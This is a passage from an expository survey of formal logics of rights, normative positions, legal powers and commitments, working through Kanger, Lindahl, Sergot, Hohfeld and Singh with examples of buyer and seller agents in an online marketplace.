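| K2 | O ¬E_x L ∧ O ¬E_x ¬L | A rival seller's agent must leave the entry alone. |
| K3 | O E_x L | An advertising agent must keep the goods on the list. |
| K4 | P E_x L ∧ P ¬E_x L ∧ O ¬E_x ¬L | An assistant agent may add the goods but may not remove them. |
| K5 | O E_x ¬L | A moderator must remove the goods because someone stole them. |
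| K6 | O ¬E_x L ∧ P E_x ¬L ∧ P ¬E_x ¬L | A moderator may remove the goods or leave them, but may not add them. |

An ordinary rule can leave a lot undecided. In the table, "The assistant agent may add goods to the list" is true in K1, K3 and K4. If the operator means K4 but a programmer implements K1, the assistant will be able to delete the entries of every seller it works for.

With two agents there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of positions. Ten of these are inconsistent because, if one agent must see to L, no other agent may see to ¬L, just as b may not block a's payment. A duty to see to L (K3) therefore clashes with K1, K5 and K6, which all permit the other agent to see to ¬L. Likewise, K5 clashes with K1, K3 and K4. This makes five different clashes, because K3 with K5 appears in both lists. Each can occur with the agents either way round, which gives ten. Kanger called the other 26 pairs the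 atomic types of rights relation.

### From 26 positions to 255

Lindahl noticed that Kanger's formula for K1 is true of two different situations. Sergot illustrates the first with a judge who may send a prisoner to prison and may also see to it that the prisoner does not go, but must do one or the other because a judge has to decide. Ben's agent is in the second situation, since it may add its goods to the list, remove them, or do nothing about them.

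Lindahl therefore started from three mutually exclusive acts: x sees to L, x sees to ¬L, or x does neither and is passive. A position specifies which of these x may do. There are 2³ = 8 possible choices, but x must be permitted to do at least one act, so seven positions remain. They are Kanger's six with K1 split in two. Two agents have 7 × 7 = 49 pairs of positions. Fourteen are inconsistent because one agent has a duty to see to something while the other may see to its opposite, which leaves 35.

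These 35 types describe each agent separately, which is not always enough. Suppose the marketplace requires somebody to confirm each delivery, and either a or b may do it. With C for "the delivery is confirmed", the rule is

O(E_a C ∨ E_b C) ∧ ¬O E_a C ∧ ¬O E_b C

The duty falls on the two agents together but on neither alone. To cover such cases, Lindahl considered joint conduct. Each agent has three possible acts, which gives nine combinations, but a cannot see to C while b sees to ¬C, or the other way round, so only seven are possible. Again, at least one combination must be permitted, which gives 2⁷ − 1 = 127 positions.

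Sergot's analysis is finer still because it also records whether the statement is true when an agent is passive. Suppose that concert tickets may appear on the list only if the seller's own agent, b, put them there. If L now means that the tickets are on the list, the rule is O(L → E_b L). Lindahl's positions cannot express this rule because they treat b's passivity the same way whether or not the tickets are on the list. In Sergot's version, L is either true or false, and in each case each of the two agents either has or has not brought that about. This makes eight possibilities and 2⁸ − 1 = 255 positions. A third agent would raise the number of positions to 65,535, and Sergot doubts whether people can use the most detailed analyses.

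The extra detail matters for agents that negotiate or supply information. As Sergot recounts, Andrew Jones and Xavier Parent applied the same procedure in 2008 to what one agent may tell another. Suppose a asks whether the old cello has a crack. Agent b can say that it has, say that it has not, say both and leave a with conflicting information, or stay silent. These four acts give 2⁴ − 1 = 15 positions. None of them expresses the rule that b may stay silent but may not lie, because saying there is no crack is honest for one cello and a lie for another. If the analysis also records whether the crack exists, there are eight possibilities. The rule permits four of them, since b may stay silent or tell the truth whether or not there is a crack.

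### The neighbours' fence

These counts don't show which positions should be called rights. Sergot addresses this question with Lindahl's example of two neighbours, a and b, where F means that there is a fence on the boundary between their properties. Neighbour a has a right to put up a fence, and Sergot builds the formula for this right in four parts.

P E_a F means that neighbour a may see to it that there is a fence. This is a weak permission, compatible with b having permission to tear the fence down the next morning.

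The formula ¬P E_b ¬F means that neighbour b may not see to it that there is no fence. This part protects a, who would otherwise have only a liberty.

¬O E_a F means that neighbour a has no duty to see to the fence. This part makes the fence neighbour a's choice, because the first two parts would also be true if a local by-law ordered neighbour a to build one.

P(E_a F ∧ ¬E_b F) means that neighbour a may see to the fence without b also seeing to it. P E_a F alone does not express this, because a permission to do something jointly implies a permission to do it. If the neighbours were allowed to build a fence only together, a would still see to the fence whenever they built one, so P E_a F would be true.

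Together they read:

P E_a F ∧ ¬P E_b ¬F ∧ ¬O E_a F ∧ P(E_a F ∧ ¬E_b F)

The last part of the formula implies the first, so one could shorten it. Sergot calls the formula an approximation to a "vested right", which is a liberty combined with a duty on others not to interfere. The formula does not express that b owes this duty to a, because the operators have no argument place for a counterparty.

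Neighbour b has the same right, so one can add the same formula with the names exchanged. Each neighbour is then in position K4, since each may see to the fence or refrain, and neither may see to its absence. The two formulas still do not determine everything. They leave three yes-or-no questions open:

- May there be no fence at all?
- May there be a fence that neither neighbour sees to, for example one that the council puts up?
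- May both neighbours see to the fence, for example by building it together?

Any combination of answers is consistent with the formulas, so eight of Sergot's 255 positions remain. If the first two answers are both no, the neighbours together have a duty to see to a fence, though neither has that duty individually. Sergot uses the example to argue that even simple cases need a computer program to keep track of the questions.

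The formulas also forbid b to take down a fence that b built alone and that a never cared about, since neither may see to it that there is no fence. Most neighbours would not want this. A narrower protection would be ¬P E_b ¬E_a F, which forbids b to see to it that a does not see to a fence. Sergot mentions adding this formula to cover another sense of "prevent", such as locking a's tools away. Using it as a replacement would come closer to what the neighbours need, although the result depends on the logic of action adopted for E.

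Another difficulty is that E_b ¬F covers both tearing down a fence and stopping one from going up. Sergot proposes to separate these by writing 0:F if F is true at the start of a change and 1:F if it is true at the end. The formula ¬P E_b(0:F ∧ 1:¬F) then forbids b from removing an existing fence and leaves open whether b may keep a new one from being built. The original formula also does not cover failed attempts at interference or specify what b would owe a after interfering.

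In a market, the choice of F determines whether agents may compete. Suppose that Ada's agent a and a rival agent c both want the cello, and that a has a vested right from the operator that F. If F means that a's bid is in the order book, c may not delete the bid but may outbid it. If F means that Ada owns the cello, c may not buy it first. An operator who wants a competitive market should protect the act of bidding and leave the result as a bare liberty for each buyer.

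### When a permission binds the other party

Many acts under a contract need both parties, unlike building a fence, which a neighbour can do alone. Ada wanted to see the goods before paying, so suppose the contract permits a to inspect them through a camera in Ben's storeroom, and b has to switch the camera on. Even if b never interferes, a cannot use this permission while the camera is off.

In *Types of Rights in Interacting Two-Party Systems*, Pace and Schapachnik give permission a stronger meaning for such cases. They model each party as an automaton, a set of states with transitions between them, and label each transition with the set of actions that take place in it. A shared action can happen only when both parties take part. The contract attaches permissions and obligations to the states. In a state where *a* may inspect the goods, *b* must offer at least one transition that includes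 the inspection and is compatible with *a*'s other duties. If *b* offers none, *b* violates the contract, even if *a* did not plan to inspect them.

A party breaks an obligation when a transition takes place without the required action, but violates the other party's permission when a state gives that party no opportunity to use it. If a can perform an action alone, such as saving a picture of the goods, b has nothing to provide and cannot violate the permission. Pace and Schapachnik also define a delayed permission, which the other party has to grant within a given number of steps. With a delay of two steps, b would have time to move the goods in front of the camera.

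Prohibitions on shared actions are similarly ambiguous. If agent a is not permitted to inspect Ben's other stock, this could mean that a must not look or that b must not show it. Pace and Schapachnik put the duty on the party that lacks the permission, but note that it could fall on the other instead.

Applying Kanger's method to this model gives 22 atomic types of right, where Kanger found 26. The four missing types are those in which one party has a duty to see to something, or to its opposite, while the other must stay passive. Kanger's logic allows b to have a duty to deliver the goods while a has a duty to take no part in the delivery. But if delivery is a shared action that includes a's acceptance, b cannot do its duty unless a breaks its own. So the number of possible types of right depends on how one models action. The 22 types suit handovers and payments that need acceptance, and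 the 26 suit acts that one party can carry out alone.

### Rights as strategies

Social choice theorists, who study how individual choices and preferences combine into collective results, have used games to analyze rights. In 1970 Amartya Sen described a right as a decisive say over certain pairs of outcomes. In 1981 Peter Gärdenfors described it as a person's or group's ability to restrict which outcomes can occur. Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura argued in 1992 that Sen's version does not fit the ordinary idea of a right, and that having a right means being free to choose among certain strategies. All of this can be stated with a game form, which lists the players, the strategies open to each, and the outcome of every combination of strategies. Adding the players' preferences makes a game form a game.

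Suppose agent a may connect to the storeroom camera on Monday or Tuesday, and agent b may switch it on for one of those two days. Neither learns the other's choice in time.

| | b switches the camera on for Monday | b switches the camera on for Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| a connects on Monday | a sees the goods | a sees nothing |
| a connects on Tuesday | a sees nothing | a sees the goods |

Both agents may choose either day, so all four results are possible without either agent breaking a norm. If a's right is the set of strategies {Monday, Tuesday}, b respects it even when a connects to a camera that is off. But a cannot guarantee an inspection, because whichever day it picks, b may have picked the other. Under Pace and Schapachnik's definition, by contrast, if a had permission to inspect on Monday, b would be in violation if the camera was off that day.

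*Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (2024) distinguishes permitted actions that ensure an outcome from those that merely admit it, meaning they leave it possible. The paper's example is a factory that pollutes a river with fish in it. If a contract obliges the factory to dump at least 30 grams of pollutant a day, dumping 35 grams is permitted and ensures that the fish survive. If the contract requires at least 50 grams, no permitted amount ensures their survival, though some permitted amount still admits it. Agent a is in the second situation, since both of its permitted strategies admit an inspection but neither ensures one.

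The operator can ensure that agent a is able to see the goods without giving it more days to choose from. If agent b has to announce its day in advance, agent a can connect on that day and will see the goods, provided that b keeps to the announcement. Agent b now chooses first, so agent a can use a strategy that depends on b's choice.

An agent can also have an ability that it is not permitted to use. Suppose a fault in the camera lets any agent switch it on remotely. Agent a can then secure an inspection on either day, although the operator forbids agents to use the fault. If the game form listed everything that a can physically do, a would appear to have a right to break into the camera. The game form must therefore list only the strategies that a may use, and somebody has to decide what is permitted before drawing it up.

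## Powers and immunities: who can change the relations between agents?

Ben's agent b had no duty to deliver anything until Ada's agent a sent a message accepting b's offer. The same message from other agents would not have put b under any duty, so a had what Hohfeld called a power. Sergot acknowledges that the theory of normative positions does not cover powers.

### Power, permission and ability

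Hohfeld warned readers to distinguish a legal power from the physical power to do what exercising it requires, and both from the privilege of doing so. Sileno, Boer and van Engers quote the warning in *On the Interactional Meaning of Fundamental Legal Concepts* and note that Makinson supported it. Makinson's example was a priest whose church forbids him to marry a certain couple. If he performs the ceremony anyway, the church may discipline him, but the marriage is valid. A priest who was also too ill to speak on the day of the wedding would have neither permission nor the physical ability to marry the couple, but unlike the organist, he would still have the legal power to do so.

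In a marketplace, each of the three can occur without either of the others.

| Agent a has | Agent a lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| power | permission | The marketplace fines any agent that makes more than ten purchases an hour. Agent a's eleventh purchase breaks the rule but is still binding. |
| permission | power | No rule stops a from accepting an offer that has expired, but the message creates no duties. |
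| power | ability | b's offer to a is open, but a's network connection is down. |
| ability | power | a can send a message that purports to cancel a sale between two other agents, but the sale stands. |
| permission | ability | a may inspect the goods by camera, but the camera is broken. |
| ability | permission | a can copy b's product photographs, but the marketplace forbids copying. |

Lacking permission and lacking power also have different consequences. Markovich reports Makinson's observation that people who act without permission can expect a sanction, while people who act without power do not actually perform the act. An operator who wants to limit purchases can therefore either fine a for the eleventh purchase or make that purchase void. With a fine, b can rely on the sale and a bears the cost. If the purchase is void, b may have packed the goods for nothing. *Reflections on the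 design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* reports that supporting both concepts was an explicit design goal of eFLINT.

Duties can also change without anyone exercising a power. For example, b's duty to deliver the old cello may end if a flood destroys it. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) points out that Hohfeld tied power to deliberate control over the change. This condition is hard to apply to programs, since a bug might cause a to accept an offer. An operator can avoid asking what a intended by treating every correctly formed acceptance as binding.

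### Why power is not a kind of permission

In 1977 Lindahl proposed to define power in terms of permission. On his definition, a's power to put b under a duty to deliver would be

P E_a O E_b *delivered*

In words, a may see to it that b has a duty to deliver. The definition needs no new operator, and the logic of power follows from the logics of permission and action. But Dong and Roy (2021), in *Dynamic Logic of Legal Competences*, object that the definition fails to distinguish what an agent has the legal power to do from what it is permitted to do, a problem that the eleventh purchase illustrates.

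1. If a's power to create b's duty is a permission to create it, a has the power only when it has the permission.
2. By making the eleventh purchase, a creates a duty for b to deliver, so a has the power to do so.
3. The marketplace forbids a to make an eleventh purchase, so a has no permission to create that duty.
4. Agent a therefore has the power without the permission, which contradicts line 1.

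Dong and Roy take a similar case from German law. A person asks an agent to buy supplies for at most 500 euros, and the agent spends 600. The purchase breaches the agent's contract but normally still binds the person who gave the instruction.

The definition also grants too many powers. P expresses weak permission, so P E_a O E_b *delivered* is true whenever nothing forbids a from creating the duty. If no rule forbids a from binding sellers who have made no offer, a would have the power to bind all of them.

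The best defence of Lindahl is that the German case involves two sets of rules. The contract forbids the purchase, but the Civil Code does not, so power could be permission under the rules that govern sales. This defence fails for the priest and the eleventh purchase, where the same institution forbids the act and recognises its result. A defender could split the marketplace's rules in the same way, into rules of conduct and rules about valid sales. However, "permitted by the rules about valid sales" would then just mean "valid", so this kind of permission would be another name for power.

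*DPCL* (2022), which presents a language for normative specifications, suggests the opposite reduction. It hypothesizes that suitable rules can rewrite specifications of duties as specifications of powers. For example, b's duty to deliver might become a's power to obtain a refund after day 5. This reduction would face the problem that Markovich found with defining claims by the power to sue, which is that a child can have a claim without the power to enforce it.

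### When a message counts as acceptance

Jones and Sergot gave a different analysis in *A formal characterisation of institutionalised power* (1996). An institution has rules under which a designated act by a designated agent counts as creating a new state of affairs. Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency*, illustrate this with an auction, where raising a hand counts as making a bid. Jones and Sergot write ⇒_s for "counts in institution s as", so that x's power to bring about B by bringing about A is

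E_x A ⇒_s E_x B

They also use an operator D_s, which we can read as "it is official in s that". If A counts in s as B, and A is true, then D_s B is true.

Suppose that b offers the goods to a for 100 euros and keeps the offer open until noon. Let *sent* mean that an acceptance of this offer reaches the marketplace, m, before noon, and let *agreed* mean that a and b have an agreement. The marketplace has two rules:

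E_a *sent* ⇒_m E_a *agreed*

*agreed* ⇒_m (O_{a→b} E_a *paid* ∧ O_{b→a} E_b *delivered*)

At eleven o'clock, a sends its acceptance.

1. E_a *sent* is true.
2. D_m E_a *agreed*, by the first rule.
3. D_m *agreed*, because whatever an agent sees to is the case, and this also holds for what is official in m.
4. D_m (*agreed* → (O_{a→b} E_a *paid* ∧ O_{b→a} E_b *delivered*)), because a counts-as rule is also a constraint within the institution.
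5. D_m (O_{a→b} E_a *paid* ∧ O_{b→a} E_b *delivered*), from lines 3 and 4.

It is now official in the marketplace that a owes b the payment and b owes a the delivery. If a rival agent c had sent the message, the first rule would not have applied, because it covers only a. The rules do not settle whether a is permitted to send the message, which the operator can regulate separately. D_m limits the result to the marketplace, so a court would not contradict line 5 by holding that there is no contract.

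An ordinary "if … then" cannot replace ⇒_m, because in elementary logic, if the message leads to an agreement, it also leads to "an agreement or a flood". Jones and Sergot found it bizarre to say that an act counts as bringing about such an alternative, and chose a logic in which this does not follow.

Counts-as rules also have exceptions. Governatori and Rotolo note that raising a hand may not count as a bid if the person also scratches their head. Agent a might accept b's offer "if delivery is free", which the marketplace should not treat as an acceptance. Governatori and Rotolo handle such cases with defeasible rules, which higher-priority rules can override. Here, a rule that conditional acceptances create no agreement would override the general rule. They also include an operator for attempts, so the marketplace could record that agent a tried to accept and failed. Their logic covers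 only one agent at a time, so it would need an extension to describe what an acceptance does to agent b.

The connective ⇒_s expresses how a message acquires legal meaning, but a formula that uses it need not specify whose rights and duties change. In the example, the directed duties in the second rule provide this information. Markovich argues that power in Hohfeld's sense is always power over someone. An American state can summon its registered citizens to serve on a jury, but it cannot impose that duty on Markovich, because she is a Hungarian citizen. The counts-as formulas also have no symbols for before and after, so they do not express that b was free at ten o'clock and bound at eleven.

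### Acceptance as an update

*The Order of Physical Law* (2025) argues that standard deontic logic has no internal account of how legal relations change, so every change has to come from outside the logic. Dynamic logic adds a before and after, so one can write that a statement B is true after a certain act. Markovich adapts a tool from the logic of knowledge, in which publicly announcing a fact eliminates every case where the fact is false. On her account, exercising a power also eliminates cases. Dong and Roy point out that this makes the change irreversible, because the eliminated cases cannot be recovered.

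Dong and Roy therefore keep all the cases and rank them. Each ordered pair of agents has its own ranking, based on how well each case meets the first agent's duties to the second. In simple models, b owes a the delivery if the goods arrive in all the cases ranked best for the pair (b, a). A power consists of one or more acts, each with a precondition for performing it. An act can change certain facts and can also impose a new ranking. The new ranking takes priority, and the old one is used only to break ties.

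Before agent a accepts agent b's offer, cases with and without delivery rank equally for (b, a), and cases with and without payment rank equally for (a, b). Agent a can accept only while the offer is open. Acceptance moves delivery above non-delivery in the first ranking and payment above non-payment in the second. This creates b's directed duty to deliver to a and a's directed duty to pay b. The marketplace can later change the rankings again by annulling the sale because of fraud.

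In Dong and Roy's parking example, Ivy has parked without displaying a permit, but she does not owe the city a fine until John, a parking officer, issues a ticket. His superior, Mary, can cancel the ticket and with it the duty to pay. John and Mary change a relation between two other parties, so Dong and Roy define power as a relation between the party who acts and the two parties whose relation changes. The marketplace likewise needs a power over the relation between a and b to annul their sale.

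The logic also has a defect in the parking example. After John issues the ticket, it implies that Ivy owes it to the city to park without displaying a permit. Dong and Roy acknowledge this and trace it to their treatment of conditional duties, which most ranking-based accounts share.

Their language also describes the effects of an act but does not directly express whether an agent may perform it. To represent permission, they add a violation constant V, like Anderson's S, and define an act as permitted if an agent can perform it and V is false afterwards. For the 600-euro purchase, they stipulate that V becomes true. The model thus separates power from permission, but it does not derive the violation from the 500-euro limit.

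Dong and Roy prove that any statement about the effects of an act is equivalent to a statement about the situation before the act. Their translation uses a full description of the act, including its preconditions and effects, whereas Lindahl, who tried to define power in terms of duties and permissions, used only a permission to bring about the result. Dong and Roy admit that the translated formulas are too complex to give much insight into how powers and duties are related.

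Other dynamic logics describe acts in more detail. In *Modelling Legal Relations With Dynamic Logic*, Van Eijck and Ju (2016) allow agents to perform actions in sequence and choose between them, which could represent an offer followed by an acceptance. They call their model a gross oversimplification because it leaves out the flow of time. *Modeling dynamics of legal relations with dynamic logic* (2024) represents agents' abilities to change facts separately from their legal powers. The logic of Rong and Ding covers both power and persistent duties. Modelling a sale requires both, since a's power to accept ends at noon but b's duty lasts until delivery.

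### Do powers and duties have the same structure?

Hohfeld arranged the claim and its relatives in one square and power and its relatives in another, which suggests that the two groups obey the same logic. Pascucci and Sileno, in *The search for symmetry in Hohfeldian modalities*, show that the usual definitions do not bear this out. The definition of liberty switches from A to not-A, but the definition of immunity does not:

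Immunity(y, x, A) ↔ ¬Liability(y, x, A)

Pascucci and Sileno restore the symmetry by replacing each square with a hexagon, which has an extra corner for what is neither required nor excluded. Liberty then means having neither a duty to do A nor a duty to refrain from it. An immunity of the same form would mean the other party can impose neither duty.

They also distinguish three meanings of power, which matter more for a marketplace:

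- **Outcome:** x can give itself a claim that y do A. Agent a has this power when it can accept b's offer and so acquire a claim to delivery.
- **Change:** x can create the claim, create a claim to the opposite, or remove the claim. This also covers b's power to release a from its debt.
- **Force:** x's instruction to do A creates either a duty to do A or a duty to do the opposite. An agent that owes obedience to the marketplace is in the first situation. If the marketplace requires agents to refuse any payment that a suspended seller requests, the seller's request creates a duty not to pay.

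An operator who defines power only by its outcome will leave out waivers. That definition also doesn't cover the duty that *a* takes on by accepting, because under it the party with the power also gains the claim. To represent *b*'s new claim to payment, the operator needs the more general relation that Pascucci and Sileno call Ability, which links an agent's act to whatever legal relation results.

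Sileno, Boer and van Engers draw another parallel between duties and liabilities by interpreting a liability as an obligation to recognise a change that another party has made. They model a sale as two processes that run side by side, one for the buyer and one for the seller, in which each party has to recognise what the other has done. If the buyer ignores the seller's offer, nothing further happens, but if the seller ignores the buyer's acceptance, the buyer waits for goods that the seller does not think it has sold.

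Under this interpretation, a programmer must make b update its records when an acceptance arrives. But if b's duty to deliver depended on that update, b could avoid the duty by ignoring messages. The marketplace therefore needs a rule that the acceptance takes effect at a fixed point, such as when the message reaches m's server, whether or not b acknowledges it.

### Immunity against changed terms

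An immunity is the absence of a power in another party, as Markovich and colleagues explain, so it protects its holder only against that party. After the sale, a is immune to a price rise by b, but this immunity does not protect a against the marketplace. Suppose the terms of use let the marketplace operator change delivery times by notice. On day 2 the operator announces that sellers have until day 10, and b delivers on day 8.

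If the clause gives the operator power over existing sales, a had no immunity against the change, and b has delivered on time. If the clause covers only future sales, the notice does not affect a's claim, and b is three days late. In an intermediate case, the operator has power over existing sales but has promised not to use it. The notice still moves the deadline to day 10, so a can complain about the operator but not about b.

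Dong and Roy give two definitions of power and immunity. Under the first, the operator has a power regarding b's duty to deliver by day 5 if the operator can perform some act after which the duty holds. This definition of power is too broad, because the operator would have a power even if none of its acts changed the duty. Agent a would also wrongly count as immune if every act open to the operator would abolish the duty, because the duty would not hold after any of them.

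The second definition starts from the relations in force. The operator has a power over a duty if some act that the operator can perform would end it. Otherwise, the duty is immune. The notice would end b's duty to deliver by day 5, so this definition correctly gives a no immunity. But it applies only to a particular situation, so the operator's powers may have to be worked out again for each sale.

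To protect existing sales, the operator can add a precondition to its power, so that a notice changes delivery times only for offers that nobody has accepted yet. Once a has accepted, the operator cannot use the power on this sale. But if the operator also has the power to amend its terms, it could delete the precondition with one notice and move the deadline with a second. The first notice would not change b's duty, and the second would work only if issued after the first had taken effect. Because Dong and Roy's definition considers one act at a time, a would count as immune on day 2 even though two notices could deprive it of the deadline. The operator could also give b a power to postpone delivery, which b could then use.

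Dong and Roy allow the protected relation to be a power as well as a duty. The terms can therefore include a second immunity for a, which prevents the operator from enlarging its own powers or b's powers over an existing sale. Despite both immunities, the operator is still physically able to open its database and replace day 5 with day 10, but the record would then be wrong, and b would still owe the goods by day 5.

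## Agreements built from rights

Each formula so far describes one relation, such as b's duty to deliver or a's power to accept an offer, but a real agreement combines several relations. In *Rights and Commitments in Multi-Agent Agreements*, Norman, Sierra and Jennings (1998) proposed a language in which agents build an agreement from acts that a party promises to perform and rights that a party receives.

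### Why not agree on a plan?

Theories of cooperation at the time typically described an agreement as a joint commitment by a group of agents to a goal or a plan. Norman and colleagues find this adequate in many cases but argue that a joint commitment can fix too much in advance. In their main example, an agent wants to ask the members of a special interest group a question and needs permission from the group's representative. If it asks without permission, the group may block its later messages. The representative gives permission on the condition that the agent sends the group a summary of the results if it does ask.

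This agreement does not yet require anybody to act. The agent may decide not to ask, and it owes a summary only after a query. The members need not answer. To turn the agreement into a joint plan, the parties would have to find out which members can answer, get them to cooperate and schedule everyone's actions. If a member then became unavailable, or the agent found a better way to get its answer, the parties would have to plan again.

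Norman and colleagues also want to separate rights from capabilities. The agent can query the group before the representative agrees, though it risks a penalty if it does. A theory that describes only what agents can do would have to classify the agent as incapable of sending that query.

Ada's wish to see the goods before paying fits the same pattern. A plan would set a time for the camera inspection, whereas a right lets agent a inspect the goods whenever it likes or not at all.

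### The language

The language has five main expressions. In the list, x and y are agents and *act* is any action.

- Capable(x, *act*): x can perform the action whenever its preconditions hold.
- Right(x, y, *act*): x has a right, granted by y, to perform the action.
- Done(x, *act*): x has just performed the action.
- Agree(*condition*, *content*): the content applies once the condition is true. The content is either an act by a particular agent or a right.
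- Bound(x, *agreement*): x is committed to upholding the agreement.

Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action, and effects, which are true after it. For instance, agent a can inspect the goods only if the camera is on. A right in this language is a strong permission.

The symbol ∧ joins several agreements into one. With x for the querying agent, r for the representative and *summarise*_x for the act of x sending a summary, the interest-group agreement becomes:

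Agree(true, Right(x, r, *query*)) ∧ Agree(Done(x, *query*), *summarise*_x)

Norman and colleagues define being bound by an agreement as a restriction on what can happen next. If an agent is bound to perform an act, then in every possible future it performs the act, and the other parties never destroy a precondition of that act. If the agreement instead grants an agent a right, the agent has that right, and the other parties never destroy a precondition of using it. A conditional agreement becomes unconditional when its condition comes true. A group is bound when each of its members is bound.

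For the interest group, this works as follows.

1. Both x and r are bound to the whole agreement, and therefore to each half.
2. The first half has no condition, so x has the right to query immediately. The representative may not remove x from the list of accepted senders, because x's messages would no longer reach the group.
3. Neither half requires x to query. If x never does, the second half never takes effect.
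4. When x sends a query, Done(x, *query*) becomes true, and x is bound to send a summary.
5. In every possible future from that point, x sends it. The representative may not close the mailbox that receives summaries.

The rule in step 2 must apply only to parties other than x. It treats r as bound to an agreement that x will query. If x were bound in the same way, it would have to query, and every right would become a duty.

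The translation binds only x and r, so another member could block x's messages without breaking the agreement. To prevent this, the members have to be parties too. The translation also does not fix the number of summaries. If x queries the group twice and then sends one summary, x has satisfied the formula, because a summary follows each query.

The creditor is also missing. The act by which x commits itself, Commit(x, y, *agreement*), names y as the agent that x addresses, but its effect, Bound(x, *agreement*), does not show to whom x made the promise. Herrestad and Krogh found the same loss of direction in the theory of normative positions.

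### Choices left to the designer

Some questions about rights have no single correct answer, so Norman and colleagues offer optional axioms for them. One such question is whether someone who holds a right can pass it on. A member of parliament may question the government but cannot pass this right to somebody else, whereas a trader with an option to buy a commodity can pass the option to any other trader. Under the axiom for automatic delegation, everyone who has a right to do something also has a right to permit others to do it. If the marketplace adopted this axiom, agent a could let its rival, agent c, use Ben's camera.

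To rule out automatic delegation, Norman and colleagues suggest adding the negation of this axiom. But in elementary logic, the negation of "if P, then Q" is "P and not Q", so adding it would give every agent a right to do everything. The operator instead needs an axiom stating that an agent that has a right has no right to pass it on.

Even where delegation is appropriate, the language has no way to transfer a right. Permitting somebody else to buy does not remove one's own right to buy, so after the trader passes the option to another trader, both can exercise it.

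Under another axiom, an agent may promise others any act that it is able to perform and has a right to perform. If delegation is banned, agent a cannot let c use the camera, but it can still promise to inspect the goods for c and report what it sees. If Ben wants to keep c from learning about his stock, he has to restrict what a may do with the information.

A designer can also choose how long rights last. The right to buy a certain quantity of something ends when its holder uses it, while the right to vote continues until somebody revokes it. Norman and colleagues provide an axiom for each type, but their axiom for lasting rights keeps the other parties bound in every possible future, which rules out the revocation in their voting example.

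Finally, an axiom describes "moral" agents, which never do anything they have no right to do. Taken literally, the formula is too strict. It applies to each possible grantor separately, so if the representative permits x to query but an unrelated agent c does not, x may not query. It also rules out the act in every possible future, even those in which x gets permission first. A workable version would forbid an act only at moments when x has no right to it from anyone.

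### The language applied to the sale

The sale between a and b takes one line:

Agree(true, *pay*_a) ∧ Agree(true, *deliver*_b)

If both agents are bound to the agreement, a pays and b delivers. Agent a also may not destroy a precondition of the delivery, for example by deleting Ada's address from the order. Lindahl needed an extra principle to derive this duty of the creditor, but here it follows from the meaning of being bound.

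Under this definition, a bound agent cannot fail, because b is bound to deliver exactly when it delivers in every possible future. If a flood might ruin the goods, b does not deliver in some possible future, so it was never bound. A designer can treat b as bound only by leaving the flood out of the model. The definition also counts b as bound if it is certain to deliver for some other reason, even if it has promised nothing.

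With the "moral" axiom, the language describes only agents that keep their agreements. The interest group's threat to block messages matters only to an agent that might query without permission, and the axiom excludes such agents. Without the axiom, x can query without a right, but the parties still cannot directly specify a penalty for doing so, because the condition of an agreement can be a plain fact or a completed act but not the absence of a right.

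A bound agent must eventually act but has no deadline, so it could pay on day 300. Only one agent can act at each step, so Ada and Ben cannot exchange money and goods simultaneously, and one of them must go first.

The right to inspect the goods protects agent a from interference but does not require agent b to help. Agent b may not switch off a camera that is on, because this would destroy a precondition of the inspection. If the camera is already off, b may leave it off. Under Pace and Schapachnik's definition, b would have to provide an opportunity to inspect. The parties can add this duty with a clause requiring b to switch the camera on whenever a asks.

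Sometimes the protection is too strong. Suppose b makes one agreement with both a and c that gives each of them a right to buy the old cello. Each purchase has the precondition that the cello is still for sale. Whoever buys it destroys the precondition of the other's purchase, which no party to the agreement may do, so neither buyer can ever use its right. Two separate agreements would avoid the deadlock, because neither buyer would then be bound to uphold the other's right.

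Norman and colleagues leave the monitoring and revision of commitments to future work and acknowledge that they do not fully explain how commitments end. They mention that a commitment may end because the act becomes impossible, the parties agree to release each other, or a deadline passes. They give the example of the right to cash a cheque, which nobody expects to last forever.

### Commitments and their life cycle

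Munindar Singh, who co-wrote the 1998 magazine column on Hohfeld, centred his own account on how commitments end. *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) represents a commitment as C(x, y, G, p). The debtor x is committed to the creditor y to bring about p, and G is the group in whose context the commitment exists. Agent b's duty becomes C(b, a, m, *delivered*), where the marketplace m supplies the rules and settles disputes. Each commitment has its own name, so two promises to send a summary remain separate commitments.

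Singh lists six operations.

| Operation | Who performs it | In the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Create | usually the debtor | b promises to deliver. |
| Discharge | the debtor | b delivers the goods. |
| Cancel | the debtor | b announces that it will not deliver. |
| Release | the creditor or the group | a tells b that it no longer needs the goods. |
| Assign | the creditor, if authorised, or the group | a transfers the claim to the birthday present to Cleo's agent. |
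| Delegate | the new debtor or the group | A courier's agent takes over the delivery. |

Assignment provides the transfer missing from Norman and colleagues' account, because a stops being the creditor when Cleo's agent replaces it. Delegation does not have to free the original debtor. In lecture slides for *Service-Oriented Computing* (2019), Singh keeps that debtor ultimately responsible.

Singh later made commitments conditional by default. The version in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* leaves out the group and has two statements, one for the condition and one for what is promised. C(b, a, *paid*, *delivered*) means that b has committed to a that it will deliver if a pays. As before, *paid* means paid by day 3 and *delivered* means delivered by day 5. The commitment is "conditional" until a pays and "detached" afterwards. Agent a's commitment to pay,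 C(a, b, true, *paid*), has a condition that always holds, so it is detached from the start. The table shows what happens to both commitments in several versions of the sale.

| What happens | a's commitment to pay | b's commitment to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| The agents agree on day 1. | detached | conditional |
| a pays on day 3. | satisfied | detached |
| a pays, and the goods arrive on day 5. | satisfied | satisfied |
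| a pays, but the goods do not arrive by day 5. | satisfied | violated |
| a does not pay by day 3. | violated | expired |
| a finds a cheaper seller on day 2 and cancels. | violated | conditional until day 3, then expired |

Under this life cycle, agents that change the terms of an agreement have to replace both commitments. Suppose that on day 2 agent b agrees to accept payment on day 6 instead of by day 3. If b only releases a from its commitment, b's own commitment still depends on payment by day 3, so it expires. Agent a could then pay on day 6 without gaining a claim to the goods. An operator could prevent this by adding an operation that amends both commitments together.

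### Can a debtor cancel at will?

Singh argues in *Commitments in multiagent systems* that a debtor can create and cancel commitments by its own declaration, though cancelling can still have consequences. A marketplace might excuse a seller who refunds the buyer after a tsunami destroys the seller's factory, but penalise one who cancels to sell to somebody else at a higher price. Preventing cancellation altogether would be regimentation, which Singh considers unsuitable for autonomous agents.

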